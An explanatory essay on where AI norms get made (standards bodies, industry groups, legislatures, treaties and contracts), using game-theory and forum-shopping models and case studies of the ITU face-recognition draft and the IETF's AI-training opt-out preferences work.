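# Choosing a venue for AI norms: standards bodies, industry groups, legislatures, treaties and contracts

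## Kinds of AI norm, and the bodies that make them

An AI norm is a shared rule about how people build, describe or use artificial intelligence, whether or not the law requires it. Engineers on mailing lists, national standards institutes, groups of companies, parliaments, diplomats and the parties to ordinary commercial contracts all write such rules. A venue is any body or process in which people negotiate and adopt a norm, including a contract.

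The same norm can go to several venues and come out looking quite different. Take "do not train on this page", the wish of a site owner who does not want an AI company to build a model out of the page's text. Here is how it might look in four places:

- Web standard: `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`
- Statute: "No person may use a published work to train a generative AI model where the owner has reserved that use. The regulator may fine an infringer."
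- Treaty article: "Each Party shall ensure that owners of published works can reserve them from use in AI training."
- Contract clause: "The Licensee shall not use the Content to train any AI model. On breach, the Publisher may end access and recover its losses."

The web line comes from *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard. A site sends the line with each page or puts it in robots.txt, the file in which sites tell crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) where they may go. A companion draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines "train-ai" as any use of a file to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. The other three wordings are illustrations in the usual drafting style.

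The statute applies to everyone in the country. The treaty article binds governments, and AI companies have no duty under it until their own governments pass a law. The contract binds one publisher and one licensee, so it does not bind a company that copies the page without signing. The web line can reach any crawler but binds none of them, since Keller and Thomson leave the recipient free to choose whether to follow a preference. They also expect a contract to take precedence where the two conflict. A publisher that has sold a training licence has normally given permission, whatever preference it has put in its robots.txt file.

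### Setting a norm and enforcing it

A venue can be good at setting norms and very bad at enforcing them, or the reverse. Setting a norm depends mainly on who may speak and how the group reaches a decision, while enforcing it depends mainly on who can detect a breach and what consequences the violator faces. A lot of confusion about AI rules comes from treating the two as the same thing.

It is hard to detect violations of a "do not train on this page" rule, wherever the rule comes from. A site can tell from its logs that a crawler fetched the page, but not whether the text ended up in a training run. A legislature can give a regulator the power to demand training records, and a publisher can bargain for a right to audit. An internet standards group has neither tool and does not want one. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do a thing,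 with no attempt to mandate its use or police it. Mark Nottingham, a veteran of internet standards work, reports that "There are no standards police" is engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect punishment.

Yet people follow many voluntary standards almost universally, because breaking one often hurts whoever breaks it. An email program that garbles the agreed address format cannot deliver mail, so nobody needs to fine its maker. A company that ignores `train-ai=n` suffers no such harm and gets more text. So when a rule calls for restraint, firms need outside pressure to follow it, from law, contract or a gatekeeper, meaning a firm or body that can shut out those who break a norm, as a web browser can refuse to load a site.

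Those who control enforcement also gain influence over drafting. In *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (2026), Nottingham argues that standards themselves carry very little power, and that the purest form of power is a large company's refusal to implement one. He recalls an engineer from a very large technology firm saying that its product would not support a specification, and clearly hinting that the group should not bother adopting it. He grants that engineers often have good reasons to refuse. Still, taking part in drafting gives a participant less influence than it seems to if another participant owns the software that has to implement the rule.

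### Voluntary standards, soft law and binding law

A voluntary standard is a published specification that nobody has to follow. Soft law is a written commitment or piece of guidance, usually from governments or international organisations, that carries no legal penalty. Binding law is a rule that a court or regulator can enforce: a statute, a regulation made under one, or a treaty for the states that have joined it. A contract is also binding, but only on the parties that sign it.

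Usage of the term "soft law" varies. The International Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses, counts standards as soft law in its *AI governance and standards* (2025), along with codes of conduct, guidelines and requirements that buyers impose on suppliers. The paper's clearest examples of soft law in the narrower sense are the AI Principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), to which 38 members, the EU and nine other countries adhere, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report on how they follow the Hiroshima code, but no court will penalise one that stops.

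A voluntary standard can gain legal force without any change to its text. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) explains that a government can cite a standard in regulation and make compliance compulsory, or it can treat compliance as one sufficient way of meeting the law. The EU prefers the second route. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a "harmonised standard" that gives detail to a law, and authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The company may still prove compliance some other way, but in practice few will want the trouble. Less formally, a judge may use a standard as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done, and a public buyer may refuse to deal with suppliers that ignore it.

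The ICC supports this approach and has a stake in it, because its members would rather governments cite specifications that industry helped write than create their own. It concedes that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace government.

### Who takes part, and how they decide

| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | Power over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF): internet protocols | Any individual; no membership | Rough consensus; the group's chair makes the call | None |
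| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C): web technology | Member organisations, with public comment | Consensus; a council rules on leftover objections | None |
| ISO and IEC: international standards of all kinds | National standards bodies | Consensus in committee, then national ballots | None directly; trade rules favour their standards |
| CEN and CENELEC: European standards | National bodies, including some from outside the EU | Consensus, then weighted national votes | Strong indirect pull when a standard supports EU law |
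| schema.org: tags that describe web pages | Search companies, with open discussion | A steering group | None, but search engines read the tags |
| Industry consortia | Companies that join | Each consortium's own charter | Only through members' market share |
| Legislatures and regulators | Elected members; officials | Majority vote; rules made under a statute | Full, within their jurisdiction |
| Treaty conferences | States | Often consensus, then ratification by each state | None over states that stay out |
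| Contracting parties | The signatories | Both sides agree | None |

The IETF does not decide by voting, because it has no members and so cannot tell who would be entitled to a vote, and anyone could pack the room. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how it seeks rough consensus instead. The chair of a working group looks for objections, asking whether anybody cannot live with a proposal rather than whether everybody likes it. The group must answer each objection on its merits, but it need not give way. Resnick concludes that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, if the hundred merely repeat a complaint that the group has already answered.

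*Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a proposal to document existing practice, lists three conditions for a decision: the group has authority over the matter, the outcome has substantial support, and someone has handled the objections. If a chair finds a lasting objection coherent and unanswered, the chair must uphold it, and the proposal under discussion stops until the group revises it or deals with the objection. Participants can appeal the chair's ruling either way. This process works well when people want roughly the same thing but differ over how to build it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Nottingham warns that it works badly for conflicts over values, where the group usually reaches no consensus. He also worries that a self-selected body of experts lacks legitimacy to settle contested public questions because it represents nobody.

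The W3C has more than 330 member organisations, whose dues pay for most of a staff of about 50, according to its *Who we are* page. Its groups aim for consensus, and if a formal objection cannot be resolved, a W3C Council decides whether to sustain or overrule it. Under rules in force since August 2025, the members' Advisory Committee reviews each specification at the Candidate Recommendation stage, when the text is close to final (W3C, 2025).

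ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have developed AI standards together since 2017, in joint committees where each country has one vote. In the committee stage they seek consensus, which ISO/IEC (2026) define as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether there is sustained opposition, which does not amount to a veto. In the ballot that follows, two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The count leaves out abstentions and negative votes that give no technical reason.

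The second test can be the stricter one. Suppose only the participating countries vote, with 14 for and 6 against. The draft has 70% support, which is more than the required two thirds, but it fails because 30% of the votes are negative. It would pass if one country switched from against to for. A little over a quarter of the voters can therefore block an international AI standard, provided they give technical reasons for their votes.

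Speed is the other constraint. ISO (2026) told its committees that from 5 October 2026 every project must reach approval within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. A preliminary idea may wait up to 24 months before that period begins. These maximums are stricter than the old rules, but they are still long for AI, where developers now replace models several times a year.

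CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and coordinate much of their work with them. Some of their members are from outside the EU, including the British standards institute, which remained a member after Brexit. CEN and CENELEC differ from ISO and IEC in their link to legislation. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards to support the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with high-risk systems. Their national members also have to adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

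Standards bodies that are formally open can still be hard to take part in. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to membership fees, drafts that outsiders cannot usually see, and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read. Most people with the necessary expertise already work in industry. The IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists for free, but following them takes working hours, which companies can pay for more easily than authors or charities can.

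Industry's own venues have fewer formalities. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in 2011 as a common vocabulary of tags that websites can use to tell search engines what a page contains, such as a recipe or a job advert. Its steering group can approve a new tag without countries having to vote on it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a consortium that writes a format for recording where an image or video came from. A format can also become a de facto standard without going through a committee, when large firms use it and everyone else copies them.

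Of the bodies in the table, only legislatures can bind people who never agreed to be bound. Regulators fill in the detail under powers that a statute gives them. A legislature's reach stops at its borders in principle, but a law that covers anyone selling into a large market also changes what foreign firms do. A higher-level law can displace lower ones, which lawyers call pre-emption.

Treaty conferences often proceed by consensus, so one determined state can delay or weaken a text. Companies and campaigners now attend many of the meetings where governments discuss AI, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out what they agree. A contract needs the fewest people. Two lawyers can write an enforceable rule on AI training in an afternoon, but it will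 bind only the two companies that sign it.

Because these venues differ so much, people with a stake in a rule take it to the one whose membership or procedure suits them, a practice known as forum shopping.

### Five kinds of norm

Natorski cites a scheme that sorts AI governance by instrument into six classes: ethical codes, industry self-governance, contracts and licences, standards, international agreements, and domestic laws with effects abroad. Sorting AI norms by what they require people to do is more useful for choosing a venue, and gives five kinds.

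Shared formats are agreements on how to write something down so that other people's software can read it. Examples include the `train-ai=n` line and the protocols through which AI agents call outside tools. Everyone gains from a common format, even a slightly clumsy one, so voluntary bodies do well with them.

Disclosure and labelling norms call for someone to reveal a fact, such as that a video came from an AI model, that a customer is talking to a machine, or what data a developer trained on. These norms usually need a format, which a consortium can supply. People also need a reason to use the format, and those the public would most like to see using labels have the most to gain from leaving them off.

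Management-process norms cover how an organisation runs its AI work. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires adopters to evaluate and reduce risks, document their data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check compliance, but they check for procedures, so two companies with opposite ideas of acceptable risk could both pass.

Other norms limit what a system may do or be used for. Examples are bans on some kinds of face recognition or on weapons that pick their own targets. The training example partly belongs here, because the tag is a format but a duty to respect it limits what crawlers and their owners may do. People drafting these norms face disputes about values, even when the text looks technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal question or a moral one.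 It also describes a European project on trustworthy AI that offers only "example metrics", an approach that can let a committee finish a document without settling such disputes.

The last kind of norm limits the development or release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A rule might require dangerous-capability tests before release, protection of the model against theft, or a halt to training past some threshold. A developer that adopts such limits alone lets its rivals take the lead, and most of the evidence of a breach is on the developer's own computers. But only a few companies build these models, so an agreement among them, or laws in the few countries where they operate, would cover most of the field.

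## Why actors choose one venue over another

Firms follow a shared format because it benefits them, but they need outside pressure to follow a norm that restrains them. This difference largely explains which venue a norm's supporters choose and why its opponents try to move it to another.

### When a norm enforces itself

Suppose two companies make AI agents that have to exchange messages, and each can use format X or format Y. If both pick the same format, each gains 3. If they pick different ones, the agents cannot communicate and each company gains 0. Economists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both companies on X or both on Y, and the only problem is choosing the same one. A published standard is enough to solve it. Once everybody expects X, a company that switches to Y drops from 3 to 0, so nobody has to monitor compliance.

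Now take two developers who could each train on web pages whose owners object. Suppose both would be better off if both refrained, because otherwise publishers will put their best pages behind paywalls. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One developer's payoffs look like this, and the rival's are the mirror image:

| | Rival refrains | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refrains | 3 | 0 |
| Developer trains | 5 | 1 |

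If the rival refrains, an actor gets 5 by training and 3 by refraining. If the rival trains, the actor gets 1 by training and 0 by refraining. So both train and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refrained. A published standard that recommends refraining doesn't change these payoffs.

A penalty changes developers' incentives. A developer that cheats while its rival refrains earns 2 more than it would by also refraining, so the chance of detection times the size of the fine has to exceed 2. If detection is certain, a fine slightly above 2 is enough. At 50% detection the fine must exceed 4, and at 10% it must exceed 20, which is four times everything the developer earns by cheating. Courts may be reluctant to impose a fine so far out of proportion to the gain, so the power to inspect training records could be more useful than a larger statutory fine.

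A weak penalty can deter only one of two rival developers. With an expected penalty of 1.5, each does best to train if the other refrains and to refrain if the other trains. The likely result is that one trains and keeps 3.5 after the expected fine, while the other obeys the rule and gets nothing.

Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes enforce a rule without a court, because each can respond to the other's breach by breaking the rule too. This only works if they can detect breaches.

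Companies can also fight over formats. A company whose products already use X would rather everyone chose X, but would still prefer Y to having no common format. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) summarises earlier economic models of such contests. In one, a committee reaches a good agreement more often than market competition does, but takes longer. In another, the backers of rival formats try to outlast each other. The better format eventually wins, but this takes longer when the backers have more at stake. Although nobody needs to enforce the chosen format, companies will spend heavily to have the decision made in a venue where they have allies.

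Few international AI standards are formats, though. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who make or use AI standards, focusing on bias in language models. Most of the standards they discuss are meant to limit harm, and the interviewees reported low take-up. Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees, and their products work without the standards. In some industries a dominant buyer can demand a certificate from every supplier, but AI companies sell to so many sectors that no single buyer can do this.

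### A model of forum shopping

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why a firm that wants approval for its technology often should not choose the most lenient body. The firm has to persuade users to adopt something whose quality they cannot judge for themselves, so users look to a certifier, such as a standards body. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give users' interests relative to the firm's. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval makes users more likely to adopt it or to pay more.

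A simplified example, not in the paper, shows how this works. Let q be the hidden quality of the technology, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a be how attractive the technology looks before anyone examines it. Users adopt it if a plus the quality they expect is at least 0. A body of strictness s approves the technology if q is at least s.

Users learn from approval that q lies between s and 1, so they expect the midpoint, (1 + s)/2. The sponsor wants the lowest s for which a + (1 + s)/2 is at least 0, which is s = −1 − 2a. The chance of approval is (1 − s)/2.

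| Attractiveness a | Lowest strictness users will trust | Quality users expect after approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (a rubber stamp) | 0 | 100% |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |

If a sponsor at a = −0.5 went to a body that approves everything, users would learn nothing from the approval and would not adopt the proposal. The sponsor does better with a body that rejects half of the proposals it reviews. It could also license its patents for free. If users valued that concession at 0.25, the sponsor would need a strictness of only −0.5 and its chance of approval would rise to 75%, but it would lose the royalties.

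In Lerner and Tirole's full model, a sponsor with a more attractive technology also picks a friendlier certifier and makes fewer concessions. At the extreme, a firm skips the certifier, as Google did when it launched its own robots.txt token that websites can use to refuse AI training.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies in electronics, telecommunications and computing. As the model predicted, bodies that favored sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the relationship was stronger in fields where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. The sample is limited to bodies that survived long enough for the researchers to find them.

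It is also unclear how far standards bodies' written rules bind anyone. The memory-chip designer Rambus belonged to the standards group JEDEC while rewriting its patent claims to cover features it learned about in the meetings. A US appeals court decided in 2003 that JEDEC's patent disclosure rule was too narrow to cover what Rambus did.

The model may fit AI poorly because it assumes that users know how strict each body is and that they are the people with something to lose. But when a police force uses a face-recognition camera, the people walking past have no say in whether it is adopted. The model also describes sponsors who want their norms adopted. When a norm calls for restraint, many of the people it covers would rather not have it, and they look for the venue least able to bind them.

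### Regime shifting

Governments also choose venues to their advantage, on a larger scale. Legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes how states try to change international rules by moving negotiations to another venue. His main case is intellectual property. In the 1980s the United States and European governments wanted stronger patent and copyright protection than they could get at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Developing countries could resist their demands at this UN agency, which had no real means of enforcement. The US and European governments moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stronger protection. The resulting World Trade Organization (WTO) could authorise trade sanctions against countries that broke the rules.

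Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, recount that developed states had earlier tried to move intellectual property to WIPO to keep it out of the UN Conference on Trade and Development.

Helfer also found that weaker players copied the tactic. Developing countries and campaign groups took their complaints about the new patent rules to bodies that dealt with biodiversity, farming, public health and human rights, and used the norms they won there to press for changes at the WTO.

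Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs are more pessimistic. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), they argue that powerful states benefit from having many narrow venues and keep things that way on purpose. Weak states gain influence by trading support across issues ("we back you on fishing if you back us on medicines"), which is hard when each issue has its own treaty and meetings. If weak states gain too much influence in one venue, a powerful state can set up another. Cihon and colleagues likewise note that the United States has led most of the successful shifts.

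Kal Raustiala and David Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) focuses more on what happens once venues overlap. It studies rules on who owns the genes in seeds and wild plants, which trade, farming and environmental bodies had all addressed with none of them in charge. In such a field, rules made elsewhere always limit what negotiators can agree. Negotiators sometimes deliberately write a rule that contradicts another body's, to force that body to reconsider. A new AI treaty would be in much the same position, because rules on trade, privacy, copyright and weapons already exist.

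### One AI body or many

Having several venues also helps, most obviously by letting people get around a blocked negotiation. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with UN weapons talks left to write a separate treaty banning landmines, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have since threatened to do the same. Leaving the UN talks kept the United States, Russia and China from vetoing the landmine treaty, but none of them ever joined it.

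Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States vetoed it at the G7. The talks moved to the OECD, and in June 2020 the idea re-emerged as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a founding member.

The other benefit of having several bodies is that they can experiment with different rules at the same time and learn from each other, an approach political scientists call polycentric governance. If a single body makes the rules, its mistakes affect everybody.

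Cihon and colleagues weighed these benefits against those of one central AI organisation, using the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties. A central body can have authority. The WTO became so powerful that environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. A central body would also spare poorer states and charities from having to follow a dozen processes at once, and it would prevent some contradictions. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged for decades the use of replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

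The main arguments against centralising are that large negotiations are slow and tend to produce less ambitious agreements. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Negotiators also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, and they weakened the Paris climate agreement so that a US president could join without Senate approval. A central institution can also be slow to adapt, and lobbyists need to capture only that one institution. However, Cihon and colleagues point out that when there are many venues, large companies are the ones that can afford to send people to every meeting.

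They concluded that the result depends on how a central body is designed, that a badly designed one could be worse than none, and that fragmentation would probably persist for now. They also suspected that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which reorganising institutions will not fix. They advised monitoring whether the existing bodies were contradicting each other, working together or leaving gaps.

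Their forecast has held up. Natorski cites a 2024 UN advisory report that counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but no comprehensive global framework. The report also found that only a few states are active in the main initiatives. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, but gave neither the power to make binding rules.

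The evidence is mixed on whether the many bodies coordinate on their own. Roberts and Ziosi found that some industry groups have formal links with the ISO/IEC committees, while government AI safety institutes have weak ones. People trying to choose a standard said they felt overwhelmed by the options. Taking part is as demanding as Cihon and colleagues feared, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Roberts and Ziosi would keep the many bodies and divide the work, so that ISO and its peers write general procedures and quicker groups write the detailed tests. Nobody has built a central body, so it is still unknown whether one would do better.

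### Face recognition at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with nearly 200 member states, also lets companies help write its voluntary standards. In November 2017 one of its study groups registered a proposed standard, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*. It attracted wide attention two years later, when the Financial Times reported on leaked documents in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The face-recognition draft provided for storing people's race and skin colour, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*.

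The companies had commercial reasons for wanting these standards. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), a standard that matches how Chinese products already work gives Chinese firms a head start. The ITU was also a sensible venue for them. The Financial Times reported that American and European companies dominate bodies such as the IETF, while firms from elsewhere tend to lead at the ITU. Experts told the newspaper that many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, said African states often adopt them because they lack the resources to write their own.

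In Lerner and Tirole's model, this is close to ideal for a sponsor, since the certifier is friendly and buyers still trust its approval. But it is only partly a case of forum shopping, because Chinese participants are also active in ISO, the IEC and the mobile-network body 3GPP, all of which *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) covers.

The face-recognition draft failed after a change of procedure. Most ITU standards go through a fast process that takes about two months on average once a text is ready. Texts with regulatory or policy implications go through an older process, which ITU kept because it requires formal consultation of member states (ITU 2006). In March 2020 the study group moved the draft to the older process. Its experts debated the draft that summer without reaching consensus (ITU 2020). In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU submitted a proposal to drop the draft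 (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2021), and work stopped that month.

The surveillance standards around it did much better:

- ZTE and China Mobile had already won approval in June 2019 for a street-light standard with optional video monitoring, as Potoroaca, in *Leaked documents show Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, reported.
- At the same summer 2020 meeting that deadlocked over faces, the experts finished standards on software-defined cameras and mobile surveillance units.
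- At the April 2021 meeting they finished one on edge computing (processing data near the camera) for video surveillance, according to ITU (2021).
- Huawei, Dahua, China Telecom and China Mobile backed ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), a standard for 5G cameras that won approval that December.

The standard most closely related to the dropped face-recognition draft covers vehicle recognition. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists three editors, including both editors of the face-recognition draft. The vehicle standard stayed in the fast process, and in October 2025 the study group sent ITU's finished text (2025) out for final comments.

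There is much less evidence on the use of standards. The experts' remark about developing countries is about ITU standards in general, and Roberts and Ziosi found no public data on who adopts which standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, worry about American overreaction as well as Chinese influence. TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to “manipulate” the ITU* summarises their view of China's efforts as mostly "un-coordinated, unsophisticated and unsuccessful", with a few serious exceptions.

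The face-recognition draft was dropped mainly because European governments opposed it, and they would probably have opposed it in any venue. But the approval procedure determined whether they had to be consulted, and until March 2020 the draft was under one that did not require it. Even with the draft dropped, Dahua can still sell face-recognition cameras and any government can still buy them, but without an ITU standard to cite.

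### Four questions for judging a venue

Four questions are worth asking about any venue before taking an AI norm there.

1. Does compliance pay when others comply? If it does, as with message formats, the best venue is usually the quickest one that the main implementers already attend. If it does not, something outside the text has to supply a penalty.
2. Does the venue bind the people who must comply? It is tempting to go where one's allies are, and end up with a fine text that binds only the allies. An ITU standard on its own binds neither the company selling a camera nor the police force buying it.
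3. Who can detect a breach, and who can punish it? These need not be the same body. An auditor who raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty a court must impose, in the example above, from over 20 to just over 4.
4. Who can block the norm, and who can leave? Removing a veto often means losing whoever held it, as the landmine treaty shows. A rule on frontier AI would lose much of its value if the country that left was home to a leading developer.

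## The AI-training opt-out at the IETF

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to write a standard that lets site owners tell AI companies not to train on their pages. The group has produced several drafts but no standard. On 30 October 2026, four large AI companies announced that they would follow a different, simpler signal written by an employee of one of them.

### What robots.txt covers

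A robots.txt file contains groups of lines, each starting with a User-Agent line that names a crawler or uses an asterisk to mean all crawlers. The Allow and Disallow lines that follow each give a path. If two of them match the same page, the crawler follows the one with the longer path, so a site with the lines `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /press-kit/` disallows everything except its press kit. Engineers followed this convention informally from 1994 until September 2022, when the IETF published it as RFC 9309 (the IETF calls its finished documents RFCs).

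RFC 9309 covers fetching and has no rules on what a company does with a page afterwards. A company can fetch an article once and use it to build a search index, train a model and answer a chatbot user's question. A single Allow line lets the crawler in for all of these.

Site owners can get around this only where a company uses different names for different purposes. OpenAI collects training material with a crawler called GPTBot and search material with OAI-SearchBot, so a site can block one and admit the other. Google uses the name Google-Extended, which doesn't belong to a separate crawler. A site that disallows it refuses the use of its pages for Google's Gemini models, while Google's ordinary crawler still fetches them for search. Owners must learn every company's names and keep up as new ones appear. OpenAI acknowledged this burden in its October announcement, *Making it easier for websites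 to express AI training preferences*.

### A group with a narrow brief

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF on long-term questions, held a workshop on the problem in September 2024, which Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) summarise in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*. The IETF approved the charter of the AI Preferences working group on 7 January 2025 and made Nottingham and Krishnan its chairs. Part of the impetus came from the EU, which was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI whose signatories commit to follow machine-readable preferences, as Alissa Cooper explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and takes part in the working group.

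The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page calls for a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling several statements about the same content. It excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, and auditing of AI training from its scope.

The work went into two drafts. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the vocabulary. Thomson also edits the attachment draft with Gary Illyes of Google, which covers robots.txt and the headers that a server sends with each page. Because the drafts are separate, other bodies can use the same vocabulary in their own formats, such as the metadata inside a press photograph.

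### How the signal works

Suppose a newspaper wants search engines to list its articles but does not want anyone to train on them. Under the current drafts it would put this in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The Allow line permits crawling, and the Content-Usage line states the newspaper's preference for how the crawled content is used. The newspaper can limit a preference to part of the site by putting a path before it, as in `Content-Usage: /photos/ train-ai=n`.

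The vocabulary draft of September 2026 has three categories. The newspaper's line uses two of them, "train-ai" and "search". The third, "ai-use", means giving a generative model a page as input when the user did not directly provide it, as when a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question. Search means picking out pages and sending users to them. The category requires a link to the original, allows only excerpts that help users judge a result's relevance, and excludes summaries.

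A recipient ends up with a value of allowed, disallowed or unknown for each category. The newspaper left out ai-use, so its preference there is unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do in that case. Search also overrides the other two categories, so a search company could train a ranking model on the newspaper's articles despite `train-ai=n`, as long as it used the model only for search.

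A page can arrive with conflicting statements, for example one in robots.txt and another in the header. Unless the recipient has some other way of resolving the conflict, the most restrictive statement wins:

| Category | robots.txt | Page header | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| train-ai | y | n | disallowed |
| search | y | (nothing) | allowed |
| ai-use | (nothing) | (nothing) | unknown |

Within a single statement, however, the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` on one line allows training. Typing errors can also turn a refusal into no preference at all. Quotation marks around the n in `search="n"` make that preference unknown, and a capital letter in a category's name makes the entire line unreadable.

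In their August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson write that the specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, or address when they should. It also does not cover legal, contractual and technical mechanisms that might create a stronger duty, or situations that might justify ignoring a preference. The September text keeps these exclusions.

The September 2025 draft favoured the recipient more. It included a list, since removed, of priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, education, research and accessibility. Some participants wanted to keep such a list so that cautious libraries and universities would not be scared off. Glenn Deen of Comcast, the media company, objected that the group had no mandate to make exceptions. Eric Rescorla, a veteran security engineer, argued that people would treat any reason missing from the list as weaker.

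Another gap affects creators who do not run their own sites. Whoever controls the server sets the preferences in robots.txt, so a photographer whose picture appears in someone else's magazine cannot set one for that copy.

### The last call that failed

In June 2025 the chairs reported that the group, which had until the end of August, was close to finishing. A design team meeting in London had given the impression that consensus was near, although Open Future (2026) recalls that the discussion of AI use had been "somewhat rushed". Two positions on the AI use category had proved irreconcilable.

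On 4 September 2025 Nottingham opened a two-week last call, in which participants say whether a document is ready to move towards publication. Rescorla replied with a long critique, which Nottingham (2025) split into eight issues for the group to resolve.

Rescorla's main objection was that the draft's categories were tied to the technology of the day. He asked the group to imagine a system that collects the same pages as today's models but trains on only a few of them and looks up the rest when it writes an answer. The result for the site is the same, since the system uses its content to generate new content. Under the draft, however, using the looked-up pages would not count as training, because they never changed the model's weights (the numbers it learns). He proposed sorting uses by their effect on the site instead, from indexing, which steers readers to a page, to substitution, which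 gives them something to read in its place. He granted that this would be harder to define precisely.

The chairs accepted much of this. In the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), they wrote that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a little like refusing the Python programming language. They wanted publishers to have a say over what the tools are used for. On 23 September, five days after the last call closed, the IETF moved both deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026.

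The IETF's *AI Preferences* slides for the November meeting in Montreal reported that "WGLC failed" (working group last call). They added that many new participants had joined since the spring and that nobody had realised how strong the disagreements were. This is a predictable drawback of a venue without members, because anybody can arrive in the final month with a coherent objection, and under the IETF's rules the group has to deal with it. It is hard to call the failed last call a malfunction, since Rescorla's example exposed a real gap in the text.

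In Montreal the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is machine-written and labelled as possibly inaccurate. By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product" and had removed much of the contentious vocabulary, according to the IETF's minutes (2026). The chairs also complained that the group made progress at its in-person meetings but little between them.

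| Draft | Categories | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Automated processing, with AI training, generative AI training and search beneath it | Failed its last call |
| October 2025 | Automated processing, foundation model production, AI output, and search as a kind of AI output | The group separated search from AI output and later dropped AI output and automated processing |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search | The group met in person that month |
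| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search | Still no consensus |

The reduced vocabulary lasted from the spring until September 2026. AI use, which the last-call draft had left out, then returned under almost the same name as in the summer of 2025. The revised deadline had already passed, and Keller and Thomson still marked the whole document as not reflecting the group's consensus.

### Why search and AI answers were harder to define

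Even the training category was hard to define. In April 2026 the group debated whether it should include spam filters and security tools. Some feared a bait and switch, in which a company trains a model for a harmless purpose and later uses it to generate text. A poll of the room favoured the broader definition, but the September draft has a narrower one limited to generative models. Still, all sides roughly agreed on what they were talking about.

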